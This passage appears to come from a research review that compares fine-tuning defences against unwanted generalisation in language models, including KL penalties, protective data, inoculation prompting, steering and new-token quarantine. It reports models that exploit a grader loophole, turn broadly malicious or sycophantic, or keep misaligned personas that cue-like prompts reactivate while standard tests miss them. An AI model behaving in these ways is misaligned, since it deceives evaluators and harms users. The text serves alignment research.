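| KL penalty | 1.58 | 0.54 | 35.77 | 3.54 |
| Activation penalty | 20.21 | 11.08 | 51.27 | 32.07 |
| Preventive steering | 0.17 | 1.88 | 29.67 | 2.83 |
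| Inoculation prompting | 9.75 | 4.75 | 52.47 | 17.03 |
| Random added data | 4.42 | 13.33 | 52.00 | 31.03 |
| Added data, original model's answers | 4.50 | 9.17 | 54.03 | 28.23 |
| Selected added data | 1.48 | 10.62 | 52.35 | 31.74 |

Adding selected data cut misalignment on general questions by 93% and left the target behaviour, misaligned medical advice, intact. The KL penalty cut misalignment on general questions by almost as much, but it also reduced misaligned medical advice by about a third. Tests with other values of λ allow a comparison of the two methods at equal target success.

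| λ | General: misaligned | Medical: misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain SFT) | 19.75 | 51.73 |
| 0.01 | 15.38 | 53.43 |
| 0.03 | 10.25 | 52.53 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 35.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

With λ at 0.03, the KL penalty roughly halved misalignment elsewhere, but the model gave as much misaligned medical advice as after plain SFT. Selected data were therefore considerably more selective than this penalty. Weaker preventive steering was also considerably more selective than the penalty, leaving general misalignment at 2.50% and medical misalignment at 52.57%. On insecure code, however, the same steering strength made 55% of general answers incoherent.

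Incoherence was another side effect. With selected data, 10.62% of general answers were incoherent, about ten times the original model's rate, whereas the KL penalty at its usual strength kept incoherence at 0.54%. The selected examples protected alignment, as the researchers had intended when choosing them, but did little for coherence. The activation penalty changed neither the target nor the side effects at any strength tried, so it was probably too weak for a fair test.

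In the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, adding 5% extra data gave less protection. Misalignment on general questions after medical training fell from 35.42% to 7.89% with selected examples and to 11.33% with random ones. Averaged over all four subjects, selection made little difference at the 5% level (4.5% against 5.2%). Raising the share of selected data to 20% reduced misalignment after medical training to 1.17%.

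Most scores come from a single training run. The paper reports the same KL setting for legal advice twice, with general misalignment of 2.21% and 2.96%. Differences this small between methods therefore mean little, but the difference between 19.75% and 1.48% is far too large to be noise.

### When the penalty blocks learning

Kaczér and colleagues also tested the defences on harmless tasks. In one, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions in which the operators had new meanings, such as "+" for multiplication. After plain SFT, it got 30% to 38% of these problems right, depending on the version. With the KL penalty, it got 0% or 1%. The other defences did about as well as plain SFT.

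The task was deliberately extreme, because the original model is confident of the ordinary meanings. But the formula for the penalty does not explain the complete failure. With λ at 0.1, the combined loss is lowest when the model gives the new answer about 91% of the probability at each position where the two rules disagree. The penalty may have been stronger in practice than its nominal weight, or it may have slowed learning so much that training ended too early.

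The result was different on a more realistic task, answering questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model's score rose from zero to 41.6% with plain SFT and to 44.6% with the KL penalty. So the penalty doesn't necessarily keep a model from learning unfamiliar material. It may matter more whether the original model already confidently predicts a conflicting answer.

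The pattern was different again for reinforcement learning, which raised a 3-billion-weight model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%. Adding 5% protective data did not reduce this gain, and with a KL penalty of 0.1 accuracy still reached 88%. Accuracy ended below its starting point with a KL penalty of 1.0 (61%) or strong preventive steering (38%).

### Why the two studies disagree

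Azarbal and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked well and adding data failed, while Kaczér and colleagues preferred added data. These results are compatible because the two teams tested different versions of both methods.

Azarbal and colleagues computed their KL penalty on protective data, where it did not directly oppose the bad medical advice, whereas Kaczér and colleagues computed theirs on the bad advice itself, so a strong penalty was bound to weaken the target behaviour.

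Both teams added around 300 examples, but the kind of data also differed. Kaczér and colleagues drew theirs from a broad dataset of requests and answers, and even a random sample cut general misalignment by 78% after medical training, so careful selection explains only part of their success. The breadth and quality of the examples probably mattered more, which fits Azarbal and colleagues' finding that a more varied safety dataset worked better.

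The studies also defined success differently. Azarbal and colleagues counted any answer that scored below 80 as misaligned, while Kaczér and colleagues set the limit at 30. An evasive answer that scored 50 would therefore count as misaligned only in the first study. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that rates of misalignment shift substantially when researchers rescore the same answers with another judge or threshold. The two teams also used different judges and models, so their percentages should not be compared directly.

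Neither study compared a KL penalty on broad protective prompts with selected data in the same model, which is the comparison a developer would most want.

### The same prompts with a different persona

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct comparison in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained models to mention goblins when the system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", and measured how often the models did so under other system prompts. They used two methods to confine the habit. One was a KL penalty applied with no system prompt, which preserves the default persona. The other was to train on the reference model's own answers, also with no system prompt.

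| Model | Protection | Goblins with the training prompt | Goblins with other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | KL penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | Own answers | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KL penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Own answers | 64.7% | 5.4% |

The two methods had almost the same effect, as the formulas predict. This supports the explanation that mixing failed for Azarbal and colleagues because someone else had written the answers. The protection also held under many system prompts that the penalty never used, without harming the target behaviour.

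Zhao and colleagues then compared the two places to put a penalty. They trained Qwen3 4B with reinforcement learning on programming problems. The automatic grader had a loophole that let the model define its own test function and pass without solving the problem. The target was better programming, and the side effect was use of the loophole. The figures are averages over four system prompts.

| Training | Problems solved | Loophole used |
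|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| No penalty | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| KL penalty with the training system prompt | 40.3% | 0.0% |
| KL penalty with no system prompt | 44.2% | Below 0.1% |

Both penalties stopped the cheating, but only the one without a system prompt seems to have kept the gain in accuracy. That gain is about four or five points, and results varied by several points between the three runs of each method, so the evidence on cheating is much stronger than the evidence on accuracy.

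The developer removing compliments wants the change in every context and needs to protect the chatbot's other behaviours. Protecting the default persona would not suit this developer, because it would teach the chatbot to drop compliments under one system prompt and keep them everywhere else. Zhao and colleagues had a different aim, which was to confine a behaviour to one context.

### Protection that fails near the training data

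Added data can make a side effect harder to find while leaving it in place. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful answers written by GPT-4.1. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the GPT-4o models gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, and the GPT-4.1 models did so for at most 2.1%.

The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string, as in the training data. When only 20% of the mix was insecure code, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Some models trained on up to 10,000 helpful answers after the insecure code, instead of alongside it, also passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt resembled code.

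Kaczér and colleagues did not run this kind of test, and their general questions contained no medical cues, so the rate may be higher than their 1.48% when a user mentions a doctor while asking about something else. A developer who mixes in protective data should test some off-target prompts that share the format or vocabulary of the training examples.

The protective answers should also match the training answers in superficial ways. If all the protective answers are long and all the training answers are short, the model may associate its old behaviour with long answers. *An Emergent Mirage* traced an apparent recovery from misalignment largely to such a difference.

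### Relaxing the penalty during training

The strength of a penalty on the training answers can vary during training. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) kept the penalty's strength, λ, at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then lowered it steadily to zero.

They tested this on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. A model with a system prompt about a favourite animal wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and they removed any that mentioned the animal. They then trained a copy of the model, without the system prompt, on the remaining solutions. On average over five models, the probability of naming the animal as a favourite rose by 3.32 percentage points with plain SFT and by 0.85 with the declining penalty. Average accuracy in mathematics rose by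 23.0 points with plain SFT and by 22.2 with the penalty. The difference was larger for Llama 3 8B, whose accuracy rose by 7.3 points less with the penalty than with plain SFT.

A penalty that started strong and was later relaxed gave a better trade-off than a constant one, and a penalty introduced late did worse than either. Near the end of training, the relaxed penalty no longer pulls the model away from the answers it is supposed to learn.

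Such protection may not work when the training data reward the unwanted trait more strongly. Solutions to mathematics problems barely reward a preference for one animal, whereas every piece of bad advice becomes more probable if the model becomes generally malicious. Kaczér and colleagues cite an experiment by Soligo and colleagues in which a KL penalty kept the effect of training on bad advice narrow, but a little further training without the penalty made the model broadly misaligned.

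### Why test on bad behaviour?

Training a model to give bad medical advice is a demanding test of selectivity. The target and the side effect are the same trait in different contexts, so researchers can measure both on one scale. A defence that merely prevents learning scores poorly on the target, so it can't be mistaken for a selective one. Training without a defence also causes large side effects, so even a small test can show whether a defence reduces them.

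The methods could rank differently for harmless fine-tuning. The original model almost never gives bad medical advice, so a penalty on the training prompts conflicts unusually strongly with the fine-tuning. Removing a compliment that is already missing from 40% of answers should be easier. The developer also wants that change to spread to every subject, whereas the ideal model in these tests shows its new behaviour in only one.

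The side effects of harmless training are also smaller and more varied. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics and programming, then measured refusals, truthfulness, sycophancy and other behaviours. Scores changed by an average of 4.68 points after plain SFT. KL penalties with weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 reduced this to 4.26, 3.80 and 2.29. In their wider comparison of four models, about half of the changes after plain SFT were improvements, and the penalty tended to reverse those improvements too. These score changes do not measure how much of the task each model learned.

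The most selective defence in the medical test depended on knowing the side effect in advance, because calculating its score requires models that already have the unwanted trait. The developer removing compliments has no such models at first, but could train the chatbot once without protection, see what else changes, and use that copy to calculate L_bad. If the copy had become curt, the highest-scoring examples should be warm answers to which it now assigns low probability. No one has yet tested the score on a change of tone.

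## Can an unwanted trait be kept out by prompting or steering towards it during training?

Inoculation prompting and preventive steering bring out the unwanted trait during training, whereas penalties and protective data preserve other behaviour while the model learns. SFT changes the weights because the model gives the example answers low probability. If a prompt or an added activation already makes the trait probable, the weights need to change less to produce it. The developer removes the prompt or activation after training.

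Both methods suit data that combine something useful with something unwanted, such as expert legal answers that open with compliments. Neither is designed to remove a habit the model already has. The developer who wants to remove compliments could therefore use these methods only to prevent a side effect, such as the model learning to be curt from the copywriter's answers.

### Inoculation prompting

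Tan, Woodruff and colleagues demonstrated the method with a simple experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They had a model rewrite correct answers to school mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 also responded to unrelated requests in capitalised Spanish. The researchers wanted it to learn to write in capitals but not in Spanish, although the training data contained no capitalised English.

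1. They wrote a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait: "You always speak in Spanish."
2. They put this prompt before every training example and left the answers unchanged.
3. They trained the model with ordinary SFT.
4. They removed the prompt and tested the model on unrelated requests.

The model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

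This may work because the prompt reduces the unwanted trait's share of the training loss. The probability of an answer in capitalised Spanish is the probability of Spanish times the probability of capitals given Spanish. In an invented example, the original model gives each factor a probability of 0.001, so each adds 6.9 nats to the loss. If the prompt raises the probability of Spanish to 0.95, Spanish adds only 0.05 nats, while capitals still add 6.9. Almost all of the remaining loss comes from capitals, so training mainly teaches the model to use capitals.

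Inoculation separated the two traits less reliably in a smaller model. After inoculation against Spanish, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the intended capitalised English in 35% of its answers under a standard system prompt, and in 75% when the prompt also asked it to be concise. Inoculation against capitals worked better, with at least 96% of answers in normally capitalised Spanish under both prompts.

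Tan and colleagues also tested whether the prompt works through what the model already expects. They first taught Qwen to write in capitals as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob", then trained it on capitalised Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" worked about as well against Spanish as the explicit instruction did, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect against capitals. In a similar test with German, "You are Alice" gave no protection when the researchers skipped the first stage of training.

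### Results on misalignment, cheating and praise

Tan and colleagues tried to prevent emergent misalignment by training models with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." This greatly reduced misaligned answers in models trained on insecure code, answers that game a grading rule, or unpopular tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. When tested without the prompt, the models still showed the narrow behaviour they had learned, including writing insecure code. This behaviour may have remained because the prompt described the broad trait rather than the task.

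A prompt works only if it describes the trait. One that mentioned subtle errors in code reduced misalignment, but a similarly worded prompt that left out the errors did not. But a prompt's meaning may not fully explain why it works. In a test of subliminal learning, training GPT-4.1 on number lists from an owl-loving model raised how often it named the owl as its favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. A prompt about hating owls prevented the increase, while one about loving birds did not.

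Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same method in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a Qwen 2 model on programming solutions that passed the visible test but failed on other inputs. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct solutions more often than before training, even though every example was a cheat. It presumably learned how to format code and follow the request without learning to cheat.

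In another experiment, they adapted the greatest-common-divisor test used by Azarbal and colleagues, training a small Gemma model on answers that both praised the user and agreed with them. Training with prompts that asked for praise reduced the praise the model later gave, but most of these prompts did not stop it from agreeing with wrong solutions. Prompts such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced that agreement, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. A developer would therefore need to inoculate against praise and agreement separately.

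Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing a prompt by measuring how strongly each candidate brings out the trait in the original model. In four of five cases, this measure correlated with the prompt's success at 0.57 to 0.90. It failed in the fifth, where the original model had not been trained to follow instructions and ignored every prompt. The developer also has to know the unwanted trait in advance, and preliminary results suggest that the protection weakens with longer training.

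Developers already use the method on large models. Africa and Holmes (2026) report in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that Anthropic used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% during reinforcement learning.

In the comparison by Vennemeyer and colleagues, inoculation did not prevent the drift towards Dark Triad traits, perhaps because correct mathematics answers contain little unwanted behaviour for a prompt to account for.

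### Preventive steering

Chen and colleagues proposed preventive steering, which supplies the trait through the activations instead of the prompt. At a chosen layer, the developer adds the trait's persona vector v to the activations h:

h′ = h + α v,

where α sets the strength. The developer trains the weights with this addition in place and sets α to zero afterwards. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model then has no need to shift in that direction to fit the data.

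Suppose the reference model's activations have a component of 1 along a flattery vector, and a component of 5 would best fit the training answers. Ordinary training would change the weights to add the missing 4. If steering adds the 4 instead, training doesn't need to change this component, and it returns to 1 once steering stops. If steering adds only 2, training adds the other 2, and the model ends at 3 once steering stops. If steering adds 6, training subtracts 2, and the model ends at −1, less inclined to flatter than it was at the start.

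The steering strength therefore has to match the data, which may explain why strong steering ruined reinforcement learning on school mathematics in tests by Kaczér and colleagues. Correct mathematics contains no malice for the "evil" vector to account for, so the weights may have learned to counteract the vector, which was then absent at test time.

Inoculation prompts seem safer than steering on clean data. Wichers and colleagues used them on training data without the unwanted behaviour and found no significant loss on the trained tasks, although one model became worse at following general instructions. Prompts are also easier to use because they require no access to activations. However, developers can adjust the strength of steering gradually, whereas changing one word of a prompt can have a large and unpredictable effect.

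### Removing the direction instead

Concept ablation fine-tuning does the opposite of preventive steering. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). The developer uses interpretability tools to find directions that represent unwanted concepts, then removes them from the activations throughout training. For a single direction v, the calculation is

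h′ = h − (h · v / |v|²) v.

During training, the developer removes the component along v, so it is zero whatever the weights are and changing it cannot reduce the loss. The developer stops removing this component after training. Casademunt and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, including emergent misalignment, where it cut misaligned answers to about a tenth of their previous level without worsening performance on the training task.

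Steering and ablation both discourage the weights from moving along v. With steering, the model can still fit the unwanted part of an answer because the vector supplies it. Ablation removes one way of fitting that part, so the model may learn another way or fail to learn the task, as happened when Nadaf removed a persona subspace.

Ablation probably works best when the target does not depend on the unwanted trait. A model can write code with a security flaw without representing malice, but it may be harder for it to give reckless advice without representing recklessness. Ablating a curtness direction would be risky for the developer removing compliments if the model represents "gets straight to the point" and "curt" in nearly the same way.

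### Is the trait absent or tied to a cue?

A model may seem free of a trait because it learned to show the trait only in conversations that contain the training prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) shows that even a prompt unrelated to the trait can have this effect. Riché and Warncke tested inoculation in seven settings, and in some of them, training prompts such as a fact about Venus also stopped traits from appearing in ordinary conversations.

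This also affects wanted traits. When Riché and Warncke repeated the experiment with Spanish and capitals on a weaker model, a fixed inoculation prompt suppressed both habits. Training with thousands of rephrasings of the prompt, so that no single wording could become the cue, restored the wanted habit but also brought back some of the unwanted one. For insecure code, rephrasing removed all protection against emergent misalignment. Each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers could not determine how much of inoculation's benefit in general comes from this effect.

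A direct test is to use the training prompt again after training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, then tested it with a range of system prompts. Up to 31% of answers were misaligned, depending on the prompt. Some innocent prompts also triggered misalignment, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which did not trigger it in the original model or in models trained on secure code.

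In another of their experiments, restoring the prompt brought out the trait more strongly than ordinary training did. The training data contained 3,000 harmless examples and 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner. The questions for those 90 answers all included the same unusual formatting instruction. After ordinary training, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions with that instruction. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced the rate to 1% or less in seven of ten models. But restoring the prompt raised it to nearly 100%, and even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back. After inoculation with a differently worded prompt, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the persona, so these results may not be typical.

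In some models, training on the model's own answers reduced the misalignment that inoculation prompts trigger after training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they restored the prompt after training, 21.6% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned if it had trained on another model's answers, compared with 11.6% if it had trained on its own. Training on its own answers also stopped prompts that only resembled the training prompt from triggering any misalignment. In Qwen3-32B, however, this method did not substantially help.

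Reasoning in the training data also seemed to help. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the restored prompt was 18.4% without reasoning and 3.1% when the data included the steps leading to each wrong answer. But the rate was only 6.3% when the researchers generated answers with reasoning and then deleted the reasoning, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the reasoning text, such as the format or the answers themselves.

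### Inoculating with a new word

If an English prompt can trigger the trait, a developer could inoculate with a word that users cannot type. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, 2026) added a token for a "quarantine" mode to a model with 120 billion weights. Before the model learned to chat, they trained it on documents in which AI systems misbehave in this mode and behave normally outside it. They later fine-tuned it on risky advice with the new token in the system prompt.

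Outside quarantine mode, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with similar system prompts but without the special documents. On broader tests, the rates of misalignment were 17% and 41%. Dark Triad scores also stayed low by default but rose sharply when the system prompt contained the new token, because the model had kept the unwanted persona and connected it to the token.

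System prompts in ordinary words could also elicit the persona. O'Brien and colleagues tested prompts that told the model it was in a certain mode, without using the new token.

| Mode named in the system prompt | Risky advice | Misalignment on broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

With the word "quarantine", the model was about as misaligned as the unprotected one. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts produced rates of 2% or less, so the words alone do not explain the increase. The method also worked less well in larger and smaller models from the same family. Ordinary inoculation prompting prevented risky advice better and did about as well on the broader tests.

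Africa and Holmes had more success by training only the vectors for the new word's token. They used about a thousand pairs of answers, each with one answer that showed the unwanted trait and one that didn't, and asked the model questions such as which of two answers had more of the quality the new word named. They then fine-tuned the model with the new word as the entire system prompt, mixed in clean examples, and deleted the word before deployment.

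They compared this with an English inoculation prompt that also used clean examples. After a Qwen model was trained on dangerous sports advice with the English prompt, typing that prompt made 32% of its answers misaligned. The same prompt made only 0.1% of answers misaligned in the model inoculated with the new word. None of 21 typed prompts, including translations and malicious personas, made that model's sports or financial advice much more dangerous than the original model's.

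A new token without this preparation was less secure. When Africa and Holmes gave it the same vectors as the word "thing", users could bring the trait back in two of the three models by typing "thing". When they gave it random vectors, typing the letter "z" brought the trait back in Qwen. Fine-tuning probably linked the trait to a region of the model's activations, and these untrained tokens were close enough to ordinary text that ordinary text could reach it too.

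Even the prepared token only hides the trait. The harmful behaviour returned when the researchers put the token back. This might suit a developer who wants to keep a dangerous skill available to trusted users, but it does not protect against someone who has both the weights and the token. An automated search that used the weights also found typed text that brought back much of the trait in Gemma and part of it in OLMo, but not in Qwen.

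The method also failed on sycophancy, which matters more for the compliment example. Without inoculation, the Qwen model confirmed 29.8% of users' wrong answers to math problems. The English prompt reduced this to 17.7%, but the new word only reduced it to 27.4%. Blocking access to a trait does not help if the model shows the trait without a cue. The new word also made the OLMo model give historical background less often, a harmless habit that the researchers wanted to keep.

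Gradient routing directs the updates from examples marked as harmful into separate weights, which the developer later removes. In the tests by Africa and Holmes, it usually let through less of the unwanted trait than the new word did, but it also lost more of the wanted habit in two of the three models. After the sports training, Gemma gave historical background in 13% of its answers with gradient routing and 89% with the new word.

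Another possible remedy is consistency training. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) applies it to inoculated models, with the inoculation prompt as the cue the model is trained to ignore. But the developer has to know the cue, and the tests by Dubiński and colleagues show that cues can be hard to guess.

### Does suppression last?

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested whether an unwanted behaviour returns when a model is trained further after the behaviour has been removed. They began with models that already misbehaved, so the study concerns removal rather than inoculation. One set had learned to follow hints that pointed to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions, and the other had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code.

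The researchers compared several ways of teaching the hint-following models to ignore the hints. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the bad answers. PEARL is a version of GRPO that also starts some practice answers partway through a bad one, so that the model learns to recover. "Followed the hint" is the share of questions for which a model gave the correct answer without a hint but switched to the suggested wrong answer with one.

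| Training | GPT-OSS-20B: correct despite hint | GPT-OSS-20B: followed the hint | Qwen3-4B: correct despite hint | Qwen3-4B: followed the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 26.1% | 42.9% | 19.8% |
| Trained to follow hints | 14.0% | 70.3% | 9.7% | 71.9% |
| Then SFT | 51.1% | 5.9% | 45.6% | 3.9% |
| Then gradient ascent | 31.8% | 44.7% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Then GRPO | 50.8% | 6.6% | 1.3% | 74.8% |
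| Then PEARL | 55.4% | 2.0% | 48.1% | 1.6% |

Gradient ascent damaged Qwen's ability to answer questions. The model hardly ever followed the hint, which makes the method look the most successful, but it also got almost every question with a hint wrong. GRPO alone failed in Qwen, probably because a model that nearly always follows the hint produces few good answers to reinforce. Running one pass of SFT before GRPO reduced hint-following to 1.3%, but accuracy on questions without hints was about nine points lower than with PEARL.

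He and colleagues then trained the repaired models further, either on the data that had originally taught the bad behaviour or on 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples. They found that SFT often left the behaviour easy to reactivate, while in most settings it returned least after PEARL. PEARL's advantage was clearest for broad misalignment, where there was no identifiable cue and the researchers had to use general safety data. For Qwen, however, hint-following returned less after SFT on targeted examples than after PEARL when the further training used a large amount of the original data.

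He and colleagues designed PEARL around earlier evidence that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that has learned only to begin well may continue badly once something gets it past the opening. The developer removing compliments could similarly start some practice answers with "What a great question!" and reward continuations that don't add more flattery.

The reasoning test is more relevant for this developer, who has no reason to train on compliments again but may well update the chatbot's reasoning. An inoculated chatbot would need the same test, with and without its training prompt, because later training might weaken the link between the trait and its cue.
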